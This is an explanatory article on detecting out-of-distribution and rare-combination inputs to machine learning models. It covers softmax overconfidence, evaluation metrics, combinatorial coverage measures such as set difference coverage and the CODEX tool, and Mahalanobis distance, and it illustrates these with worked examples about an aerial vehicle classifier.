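# Flagging inputs that lie near the edge of an AI system's training data or combine features it has rarely seen

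## What it means for an input to be unfamiliar to a model

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from. A model learns from training data, a finite collection of examples such as photographs with their correct labels. These examples come from a training distribution, which is the pattern of inputs at the source and how often each kind occurs. If nine in ten photographs at the source show cats and one shows a dog, the distribution includes that proportion, along with the usual lighting, poses and backgrounds. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source and is of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The difference matters because engineers measure a model's accuracy on inputs like the training data, and that accuracy may not hold for other inputs.

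### Why a classifier always answers

A classifier assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. In most neural network classifiers, the last step is the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each class's raw score and divides each result by their total. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. They cover only the known classes, so no probability is left for "something else". A model trained on cats and dogs therefore works as if no other class existed, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed set assumption. The model will still accept almost any input in the right format. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) points out that a digit classifier, for example, accepts pictures of clothing.

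A model can also give a confident answer to an unfamiliar input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit a probability of 91% on average. They attribute such results to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences in raw scores into large differences in probability. If one class's raw score is 2.3 higher than another's, that class is about ten times as probable. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes classifiers that become more confident the further an input lies from their training data.

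### From outliers to OOD detection

Statisticians have studied outliers, observations that differ markedly from the rest of a data set, for many decades. C. M. Bishop applied the idea to neural networks in 1994. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, credit Bishop with framing the problem as deciding whether an input came from the same distribution as the training data or from a different one.

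*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in 2017, with coining the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". Their method treats an input as suspect when the model's highest softmax probability is low. Correctly classified digits tended to score even higher than the 91% on noise, so comparing scores could still help distinguish them from noise, even though 91% was misleadingly high. Hundreds of papers followed. According to Miyai, Yang and colleagues in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2025), models that learn from images and text together have more recently blurred the line between OOD detection and neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection.

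### Three ways of being unfamiliar

In an invented example, a model classifies vehicles in aerial images as cars, trucks, buses or tractors. Its 10,000 training images all come from one type of drone camera. Of these, 8,000 show desert in daylight, 1,000 show desert at night and 1,000 show snow by day. None shows snow at night, and only 40 show a tractor.

The same warning might flag three new images for different reasons. A satellite picture of a ferry is an OOD input because it comes from another source and shows a vehicle that is not on the list. A tractor in the desert by day is in-distribution, but it lies in a region of the training distribution with few examples. A truck on snow at night is a rare combination because each feature value is common in the training data, but the values seldom or never occur together. A set of *t* features with specific values is called a *t*-way combination,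 so "snow, night" is a 2-way combination. One training image in ten shows snow and one in ten shows night, so about 100 would show both if the two were independent. Here, "unfamiliar input" covers all three cases.

The three cases call for different responses. No label on the list is right for the ferry, so any label the recogniser gives it will be wrong. The tractor may well get the right label, and training on more pictures of tractors would make that more likely. The right label for the truck is on the list, but nobody has tested whether the cues the recogniser relies on still work when snow and darkness are combined. Perhaps it recognises trucks on snow by their shadows and trucks at night by their headlights, in which case it could miss a truck parked on snow at night, which has neither.

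Detectors do confuse thin coverage with a foreign source. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) examined a network trained on small photographs in which some classes, including horses and ships, were rare. The network's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs internally) of horses and ships overlapped heavily with those of OOD images, while those of airplanes, cars and birds stayed well apart. The likely reason is that rare classes produce low-confidence predictions, just as OOD inputs do. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) reports the opposite mistake, in which models often assign OOD inputs to the most common classes. The recogniser's operators could therefore get a warning about the tractor but not about the ferry.

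Inputs from a foreign source can look ordinary. In an example from Zhang and Wischik, the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source has the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, such as 0.1. The second source's values all fall close to 0, where the training distribution is densest, so on average they look more typical of the training data than the training data do. Outlier detection, which flags improbable values, would pass nearly all of them, though every one is OOD.

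### Why "zero probability in training" fails as a definition

One definition counts an input as OOD if it had no chance of occurring in training. For example, *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) takes its test inputs from regions where the training density is zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a formal version in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They count a second distribution as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of it but has zero probability under the training distribution. Their example is a photograph of a car when the training data are labelled pictures of animals.

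The definition works when the two sources do not overlap. It fails for normal distributions, which give every stretch of the number line some probability. Suppose the training data have mean 0, a second source has mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The region above 2 holds half of the second source and 2.3% of the training distribution, and no other region that holds half of the second source contains less of the training distribution. If the second mean is 10 instead, the region above 10 holds less than one part in 10²³ of the training distribution. That share is still not zero, so even this source is not OOD under the formal definition.

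Counting only the recorded training examples would make almost every new photograph unfamiliar, because its training frequency would be zero. D'Angelo and Henning raise a related difficulty. Photographs may occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, so a little noise is enough to move a picture outside it. Few people would want to call the noisy picture OOD for that reason.

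Flagging inputs whose density under the training distribution falls below a cut-off can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and Wischik explain why with a normal distribution in many dimensions. With 1,000 independent features, each with standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly every sample lies about 32 units away from it. An input at the exact centre would pass any density cut-off, although the training data almost never fall there. Statisticians call the region where samples do fall the typical set, but D'Angelo and Henning note that a test based on it has to look at groups of inputs, while a warning has to concern a single input.

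In practice, engineers treat unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. They compute an unfamiliarity score for each input, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data, and the system flags inputs that score above a threshold they choose. The score and the task determine what counts as resemblance.

### New appearance or new class

The ferry picture differs from the training images in both appearance and content, and researchers distinguish the two kinds of difference. Under covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label doesn't, as when a truck is photographed in fog. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so none of the labels the classifier can give is correct. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write P(X) for the distribution of inputs and P(Y) for the distribution of labels. Covariate shift changes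 only P(X), while semantic shift changes both.

Researchers have changed their minds about whether a detector should flag the truck in fog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) recounts that a 2020 method called Generalized ODIN treated every covariate-shifted input as OOD. Later researchers treated them all as in-distribution, on the grounds that a good model should handle a change in appearance. An intermediate approach, failure detection, counts such an input as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. The choice matters because detectors respond strongly to appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods relied on it so heavily that they could easily mistake known classes in a new style for OOD inputs.

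Yang and colleagues agree with the mainstream view that a system should detect new classes and the model should handle the rest, but they make an exception for high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images, where a model should answer only on inputs just like its training data. This also seems the right way to decide whether the aerial recogniser should warn users about fog. The warning is useful if nobody has measured the recogniser's accuracy in fog, but a nuisance if its engineers have measured it and found it good.

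### Grading a detector, and near and far OOD

Engineers set a threshold using a calibration set of familiar inputs that were kept out of training. The detector's false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers usually report measures that account for the trade-off.

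The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four familiar truck images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unfamiliar ferry images score 3.5 and 5. The ferry scores higher in seven of the eight truck-and-ferry pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

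FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass unflagged when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If 30 ferries in 100 pass, FPR@95 is 30%, and lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", with familiar inputs as the positives. Readers comparing papers need to check which inputs count as positives, since Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. Their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

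A high AUROC doesn't rule out errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network gave very low uncertainty to some of the clothing and high uncertainty to some malformed digits.

Results depend heavily on how much the OOD inputs differ from the training data, which can range from a close resemblance (near OOD) to a plain difference (far OOD). Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label words by part of speech. Their baseline distinguished tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80. For weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, the AUROC was 0.61.

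Researchers have no agreed border between near and far OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022) separated them by content, so that near sets contain only new classes, while far sets also show an obvious change of style. That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted its test sets by how well detectors did on them, so near OOD is harder partly by construction. They list iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as far, while Valdenegro-Toro lists it as near.

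Near-OOD inputs remain difficult for current systems. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation images for pictures that belong to none of its classes. They kept 655, including one of a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". No combination of classifier and detector got FPR@95 below 51%, so every combination accepted at least half of the pictures as familiar. People had already mislabelled these pictures, so they are at the hard end of what a system would meet.

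### Uncertainty, error and drift

An unfamiliarity flag does not imply that the label is in doubt, that the answer is wrong, or that the world has changed, although a user may take it to mean any of these.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input is OOD. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. Classifiers are unsure how to label these photographs even though the photographs are familiar, and scores based on that uncertainty barely distinguished them from OOD images (AUROC about 0.6). Similarly, in the aerial example, a desert truck half hidden under a roof is familiar but hard to tell from a bus. A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. One trained on cats and dogs may confidently label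 an airplane if the airplane has a feature that tells the two animals apart.

Whether an input is unfamiliar is also a separate question from whether the model gets it wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting mistakes and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as two problems, and their digit classifier misclassified 1.69% of ordinary test digits. A model can also get an unfamiliar input right. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of training on cat and dog photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, then testing on a photograph where that pixel is yellow. A classifier that ignores the pixel will label the new photograph correctly, but one that swaps cats and dogs whenever the pixel is yellow would fit the training data equally well.

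They prove a result for cases where the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features. Given enough training examples, accuracy carries over to new data as long as those features keep the same distribution, however much the others change. An odd feature therefore reduces accuracy only if it affects the correct answer or the model's answer, and a flag alone does not show whether it does.

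Drift is gradual change in the inputs a model receives after it has gone into use. Valdenegro-Toro attributes it to the training set being fixed in time while the world keeps changing. Suppose the share of buses among the vehicles under the drone rises from 5% to 40% over a year. Each image looks like something in the training data, so a detector that scores one image at a time may never flag any of them, but overall accuracy will fall if the recogniser is weaker on buses. A single satellite picture sent to the recogniser by mistake is unfamiliar, but it is not drift. To find drift, engineers have to compare the distribution of many recent inputs with that of the training data.

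## Checking for rarely seen combinations of features

A truck on snow at night passes any check that looks at one feature at a time, because snow and night are each common in the training data. To catch it, engineers can count the combinations of feature values in the training data and check each new input's combinations against them. The method comes from software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites studies in which one or two settings were enough to trigger most software failures.

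### The procedure

1. Choose the factors to record for each input, such as ground cover, time of day and camera angle.
2. Cut each continuous factor into a few bins, so that 23:40 becomes "night".
3. Choose *t*, the number of factors in a combination, and count how often each *t*-way combination occurs in the training data.
4. List the combinations in each new input and look up their counts.
5. Flag the input if any count is below a minimum, and name the combination in the warning.

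An input with *k* factors contains C(*k*, *t*) combinations of *t* factors, so an input with ten factors contains 45 pairs. The operator gets a reason along with the flag, such as "only 4 of 10,000 training images show snow at night".

Those numbers come from a new version of the aerial example, in which 800 of the recogniser's 10,000 training images show snow, 2,000 show night and 4 show both. If snow and night were independent, about 800 × 2,000 / 10,000 = 160 images would show both. So large a shortfall would almost never happen by chance, so something must make the combination rare, perhaps that crews seldom fly on winter nights. With a minimum count of 30, the system flags the truck, although snow and night would each easily meet the minimum alone.

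A combination can also have a low count because one of its features is rare throughout the data. If 40 of the images show a tractor, independence predicts 3.2 tractors on snow, so a count of 3 is below the minimum but close to what is expected. Comparing each count with the number expected under independence distinguishes such cases from combinations that are rarer than their individual features would explain. The tractor shortage can be fixed with more pictures of tractors in any setting, while the truck shortage requires flights over snow at night.

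### Choosing factors and bins

Combinations of pixel values mean little to people, so Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, suggest using an image's metadata, the recorded facts about it, instead. The system then needs the same facts about every new image. A clock gives the hour and a map gives the terrain, but detecting snow may require a weather report or a second classifier, which can be wrong about an unfamiliar picture. The check also misses anything outside the chosen factors. It would pass the ferry from the earlier example if the ground cover, hour and camera angle were all ordinary.

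Combinations that include a label are harder to check after deployment, because the true label is then unknown. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describe a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves. It learned to detect snow instead, because its training pictures lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. Counting combinations of label and background would reveal this gap before deployment. But if the deployed system uses the classifier's answer in place of the true label, a husky in snow that the classifier calls a wolf is looked up as "wolf, snow", which is common, so the system doesn't flag it.

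The choice of bins matters as much as the choice of factors. The documentation for *CODEX*, a free tool for measuring coverage from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, mentions bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of samples, but says that groups that are meaningful in the application are likely to work best. If a wide "night" bin includes dusk, a few hundred images of snow at dusk could hide the absence of images of snow in full darkness. Narrow bins create gaps because the same images must fill more cells. For continuous features, Mahalanobis distance can flag unusual combinations without bins because it accounts for how features vary together.

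### Measuring the coverage of a data set

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible *t*-way combinations that occur in a data set. If Dₜ is the set of *t*-way combinations in data set D, and Uₜ is the set of all those that count as possible, then

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the bars mean "the number of combinations in". Engineers call the full set of possibilities the universe.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four parameters, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each equal to 0 or 1. The parameters form six pairs, and each pair can take four values, so there are 24 possible 2-way combinations. The four rows 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 contain 19 of them, a coverage of 79%. The missing five are *ab* = 11, *ac* = 11, *ad* = 10, *bc* = 01 and *bc* = 10.

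If those rows were the training data, a check on pairs would flag the input 1000, because *a* = 1 and *d* = 0 each occur in the rows but never together. The input 0001 would pass, because each of its six pairs occurs in some row, even though the full row is new. Catching it would require a check on triples, since *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *d* = 1 never occur together.

A coverage figure means little without knowing which feature values were counted as possible. Lanus and Freeman use a toy data set of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl that records whether each has hair, whether it bears live young and where it lives. If the only possible habitats are ocean and woods, the four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values, or 83%. The CODEX documentation uses the same animals but adds desert and Arctic to the possible habitats, which lowers coverage to 10 of 20 pairs, or 50%.

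Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two data sets with each other. Their set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of the combinations in one set, T, that are absent from another, S:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The backslash means "in the first but not in the second". When S is the training data and T is the data a model receives in use, a difference of 0 means that every combination in T also occurs in training, and 1 means that none does. The result depends on the order of the sets. Replacing the otter with an Arctic fox gives a second set of animals with 11 pairs. Two of them, "hair, Arctic" and "live birth, Arctic", are absent from the first set, so the difference is 2/11, or 18%. In the other direction, only one of the first set's 10 pairs, "hair, ocean", is absent from the second, so the difference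 is 1/10, or 10%.

For a warning about a single input, T contains only that input. The input 1000 has six pairs, one of which is unseen, so its set difference is 1/6.

### How many examples are enough

Both measures treat a combination that occurs once like one that occurs a thousand times. That suits software testing, because many software faults appear whenever a particular combination of settings occurs, so one test can expose them. A machine learning model, however, adjusts gradually over many examples. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that one occurrence may be too few to affect the model's behaviour. Frequency coverage therefore records the share of samples that contain each combination, which is 0.04% for snow at night in the aerial example.

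The minimum number of examples for a combination is usually set by rule of thumb. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2019), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, suggest about 30 and cite survey research that recommends 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. They checked COMPAS, a set of records on 6,889 criminal defendants in the United States, using a minimum of only 10. Each value of sex, age, race and marital status had enough records on its own, but 65 combinations of values did not, including 19 pairs. (The count leaves out any combination that contains a shorter one that is too rare, because if "snow, night" is too rare, "snow, night, truck" must be too.) Only two people in the data were both widowed and Hispanic, and both had reoffended, so a model could easily learn that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

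Asudeh and colleagues then trained a decision tree, a simple model that applies a series of tests to each input, to predict reoffending. Its overall accuracy was 76%. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, its accuracy was below 50% on a test group of 20 Hispanic women. Accuracy rose as they put back 20, 40, 60 and then 80 Hispanic women, and the gains slowed at around 40. In similar tests on the category "other races", accuracy was 39% for women and 59% for men when the training data contained none of them. Asudeh and colleagues think the men were more similar to other people in the data, so how much a missing combination reduces accuracy may depend on how closely it resembles the combinations the model was trained on.

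With 20 people in the test group, each person shifts accuracy by five percentage points, so the figure of 40 is rough. There is also little reason to expect a neural network for aerial images to need the same number of examples as a decision tree with four inputs. Engineers can repeat the experiment on their own model by removing the images of a well-covered pair, such as snow by day, and putting them back in batches. They can then set the minimum near the point where accuracy levels off.

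Frequencies also help in comparing two sets of data. In *Combination Frequency Differencing for Identifying Design Weaknesses in Physical Unclonable Functions*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended coverage to measure how often a combination occurs, not just whether it does. They tried the method on circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own responses, and looked for bit combinations that influenced those responses unusually strongly. The NIST draft's rule is to pick out a combination if it is more than T times as frequent in one set as in the other. If 50 of the aerial recogniser's last 1,000 images show snow at night, the share has risen 125-fold, from 0.04% to 5%, which would be a sign of drift as well as a reason to flag each image.

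### Telling a rare pair from an impossible one

A count of zero may mean that a combination cannot occur, that it is rare in the world, or that nobody collected it, and the count alone does not show which. If a combination is absent from 10,000 independently drawn images, its true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because a sample of this size would miss a combination that common about one time in twenty. At that rate, a recogniser that handles 1,000 images a day would receive it about twice a week, even if its surroundings had not changed.

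According to Kuhn and colleagues, engineers may assume that every relevant combination has already occurred if they have very large data sets and there are firm physical limits on what can happen. Otherwise, they should expect new ones to appear later. For example, a small self-driving vehicle might have trained in snow under cloud and on dry roads in sunshine, but never in snow under a clear sky, which is also possible.

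Asudeh and colleagues rely on an expert to write rules that exclude impossible combinations. Their expert excluded people under 20 with any marital status other than single. CODEX users can likewise remove impossible combinations from the set used to measure coverage. This makes sense for measuring coverage, since nobody should try to collect images of things that cannot exist. But the system should still flag these combinations when they appear in use, because either the rule or the record is wrong and the operator needs to know. For example, a camera clock set to the wrong time zone could cause a sunny picture to be labelled as night.

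### Why *t* must stay small

Higher values of *t* catch subtler gaps, as the input 0001 showed, but the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large for any data set to cover. Suppose there are 20 independent factors, each with 5 equally likely values, and 10,000 training rows. A particular *t*-way combination then occurs in 10,000 / 5ᵗ rows on average. The table gives the averages for a new input that is entirely familiar by construction, because it comes from the same source.

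| *t* | Combinations in the input | Average training count of each | Number never seen | Number seen fewer than 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 400 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 80 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 16 | 0.0005 | about 4,840 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 3.2 | about 630 | practically all |

A check for unseen combinations works at *t* = 4, where it would flag about one familiar input in 2,000. At *t* = 5 it would flag every input. If the check requires at least 30 examples of each combination, it works only up to *t* = 3, because almost every 4-way combination has fewer than 30.

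In real data, some values of a factor are much rarer than others, which lowers the limit further. In the aerial example, a tractor on snow at night would be expected in only 0.64 of the 10,000 images even if all three features were independent, so its absence would be unremarkable. Kuhn and colleagues report that coverage also fell as combinations grew in software tests that engineers at the train maker Bombardier Transportation wrote by hand. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 20.2% of 5-way combinations.

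It therefore makes sense to start with pairs and add triples where there is enough data. Computing time is rarely a problem for combinations this small. Asudeh and colleagues searched a million Airbnb listings with 35 yes-or-no attributes for single values and pairs with too few examples, which took about 10 seconds. False alarms are a bigger concern, because even checking only pairs (*t* = 2) of 20 factors requires 190 checks on each input.

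### The objection that most combinations are unnatural

Early coverage measures for neural networks counted combinations of neuron activity. In 2019 Li, Ma, Xu and Cao argued that natural inputs account for only a tiny part of the possible combinations, and that most of the rest come from adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the model. If so, high coverage would be little evidence of good performance on ordinary inputs. In their first experiments, they also found no link between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs that the network got wrong.

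Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, reply that coverage should be measured against another data set. Set difference coverage compares the combinations in one natural data set with those in another, so it never counts unnatural combinations. This answers the first objection well. Looking up a single input's combinations avoids the objection for the same reason.

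They also say that their results falsify the second claim, but this goes too far. They counted combinations of features of the data, whereas Li and co-authors counted activity inside the network. A link in the first case does not disprove the lack of a link in the second. Only experiments on data features can show whether unseen combinations of them go with mistakes.

### Do unseen combinations predict mistakes?

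An early case involved a model that finds aircraft in images of California. Cody (2020), in *Certification in Operational Environments*, describes about 22,000 images from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north. A model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, but one trained on the northern images did no worse in the south. Lanus, Lee and Freeman report that the northern set contained 98% of the pairs of feature values in the southern set, while the southern set contained only 88% of those in the northern set. The set with better coverage therefore transferred better, even though it was smaller. However, this was only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of identifying the set that transferred better.

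Cody and colleagues came closer to testing a warning about individual inputs. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map that a second network had learned from the upright digits. They called an image "not covered" if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never appeared in the upright digits.

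At a rotation of 15 degrees, the network was right on 96% of covered images, whose pairs had all appeared before, and 81% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. The network clearly did worse on images with an unseen pair, but only 161 of the 10,000 images had one at 15 degrees and 1,683 at 45 degrees. These figures imply that flagging every uncovered image would have caught about 7% of the network's mistakes at 15 degrees and a quarter at 45 degrees.

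Even that result overstates what a deployed system could do, because two of the four factors depend on the true digit, which the system wouldn't know. Cody and colleagues also found no link between coverage and error without the map region. When whole sets of images were compared, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were new stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. A warning system can't use it, though, because a single input always lacks nearly all the combinations in the training data.

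Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tested whether coverage measures anticipate error better after metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They used six small public data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, and divided each feature into five bins. They then trained three kinds of simple classifier and compared the training data with two groups of test examples, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. They took a larger gap in set difference coverage between the two groups to mean that the measure was better at anticipating error.

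Six data sets and three values of *t* gave 18 comparisons. The best of three learned feature spaces beat the original features in 10, tied in 5 and did worse in 3. All three worse results came from one data set, on varieties of rice, so the benefit depends on the data. The study also provides little evidence about live warnings. Cody and Freeman learned the feature spaces from all the data, including the test examples and their labels, and they compared whole groups in the reverse direction, counting training combinations absent from the test examples. The wrongly classified group is usually the smaller one, and a smaller group lacks more of the training combinations regardless of what it contains. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect their size. Consistent with this, the gap tended to be larger where accuracy was higher and mistakes were fewer.

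### Withholding combinations on purpose

All these studies compare data that differ in many ways at once. A Virginia Tech team instead removed chosen combinations from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft, and published the results in 2024 as *Coverage for Identifying Critical Metadata in Machine Learning Operating Envelopes*. As Lanus and Freeman describe the design, the team built one test set that contains every combination. For each combination, they built a training set without it, trained a new model from scratch, and compared the model's performance on test images with and without that combination. They kept the training set size, model type and training settings the same throughout.

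The slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman give p-values for five factors. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if withholding had no effect. Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the model finds.

| Factor | p-value for precision | p-value for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of natural environment) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
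| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Largest camera tilt from vertical | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, biome, hour of day and resolution had a significant effect on both measures, season only on recall, and camera tilt on neither. But running ten tests makes false positives more likely, and if the cut-off is divided by ten to correct for this, only biome and hour of day remain significant. The p-values also don't measure how far performance fell, which an operator would most want to know.

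The experiment is still the best guide to choosing factors. If a model performs equally well on camera tilts it has and hasn't seen in a given setting, flags about tilt only add noise. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage figures can be misleading if they include irrelevant factors or leave out important ones.

Having few examples of a combination is less severe than having none, but the effects are harder to predict. In their 2025 pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues made the frequencies of combinations in a public data set more uneven and trained several traditional machine learning models on it. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard methods for ranking features by their importance to a model did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. A fixed minimum count may therefore not be a reliable check. If the aerial recogniser's training set grew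 tenfold in the same proportions, it would contain 40 images of snow at night, enough to pass a minimum of 30. Their share would still be 0.04%, and the recogniser might be no better at handling them.

### What CODEX computes

CODEX (Coverage of Data Explorer) is a Python package that takes a table with one row per sample and a list of the factors and bins that make up the universe. It uses these to calculate coverage, list the missing combinations and show how often each of the others occurs. If the data is split into training and test sets, it calculates the set difference between them. If the user also supplies a model's results, it can plot performance against coverage or show performance for each combination. Other functions build balanced data sets, run withholding experiments like the one on RarePlanes, and pick the samples most worth collecting or labelling.

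*Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Department of Defense, demonstrated the tool on two sets of 1.1 million artificial radio signals each. The set that used the full range of frequencies, bandwidths and noise levels covered every pair, while the equally large set that used narrower ranges covered 17.5% of pairs. In a second test, a model did worse when the test signals shared no pairs with its training signals than when they shared all of them. The test compared only these two extremes, so it doesn't show how much a few missing pairs would matter.

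CODEX works on whole data sets, mostly before a model goes into use. Lanus, Lee and Freeman propose an application in which a commander has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. The software would compare the training data with the expected conditions and recommend using the model, switching to another with better coverage, or alerting a human whenever the mission enters a gap in the training data's coverage, which is the run-time check described here. Lanus and Freeman list building such a check into the AI system as future work, and none of these studies measured its false alarm rate and detection rate on live inputs.

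## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Counting combinations works when a few factors, such as ground cover and time of day, can describe an input. For continuous measurements, or for the hundreds of numbers in an embedding, engineers can measure the input's distance from the training data and use it as the unfamiliarity score. They have to choose a space to measure in, a kind of distance, and whether to measure to the centre of the training data, the nearest examples or the outer boundary.

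### Raw features, scaled features or embeddings

Suppose the engineers record each vehicle's length in metres and its surface temperature in degrees. In raw units, a truck 3 metres longer than average is as far from the average as one 3 degrees warmer, although the extra length is much more unusual. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation corrects this. If length has a standard deviation of 1 metre and temperature has one of 10 degrees, the long truck is 3 standard deviations from the average and the warm one is 0.3.

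Scaling does not help much with pixels, because moving a truck slightly to one side changes many pixel values but not what the picture shows. Engineers therefore usually measure the distance between images using a network's embeddings, most often those from the penultimate layer, just before the raw class scores. But an embedding holds only what the network learned to extract. Li and colleagues argue that embeddings of familiar and out-of-distribution inputs can overlap, and that embeddings contain some irrelevant information.

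The simplest distance between two embeddings is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for a Python toolkit, compares the two on a network trained on the digits 0 to 7. With thresholds set to pass about 95% of familiar digits, cosine distance flagged 37.0% of the 8s and 9s, and Euclidean distance flagged 21.8%. The tutorial describes a 64-number embedding, but its printed output shows eight numbers per image, which matches the network's eight class scores. The test therefore seems to have measured distances between class scores instead of embeddings, an easy mistake because the code runs either way.

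### Mahalanobis distance to a class centre

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For an input *x*, training data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix lists the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features. According to the 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, engineers often prefer Mahalanobis distance to Euclidean distance because Mahalanobis distance takes covariance into account.

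Suppose the two features are a vehicle's length and width, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 because long vehicles tend to be wide. For features *a* and *b* with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A long, wide vehicle at (2, 2) and a long, narrow one at (2, −2) are both √8, or about 2.8, from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

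- Long and wide: (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2
- Long and narrow: (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80

The data have a variance of 1.9 in the direction where length and width rise together, but only 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The narrow vehicle is about nine standard deviations out in that second direction. If the data are normally distributed, about 12% of training vehicles are further out than the wide vehicle, and fewer than one in 10¹⁷ are further out than the narrow one. A length or width of 2 is not unusual by itself, so the narrow vehicle is rare because of how it combines the two.

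For a classifier, a single mean for all the data would fall somewhere between the classes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the standard procedure, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018:

1. Compute the embedding of every training example.
2. Average the embeddings in each class to get the class means.
3. Subtract each embedding's class mean from it, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences.
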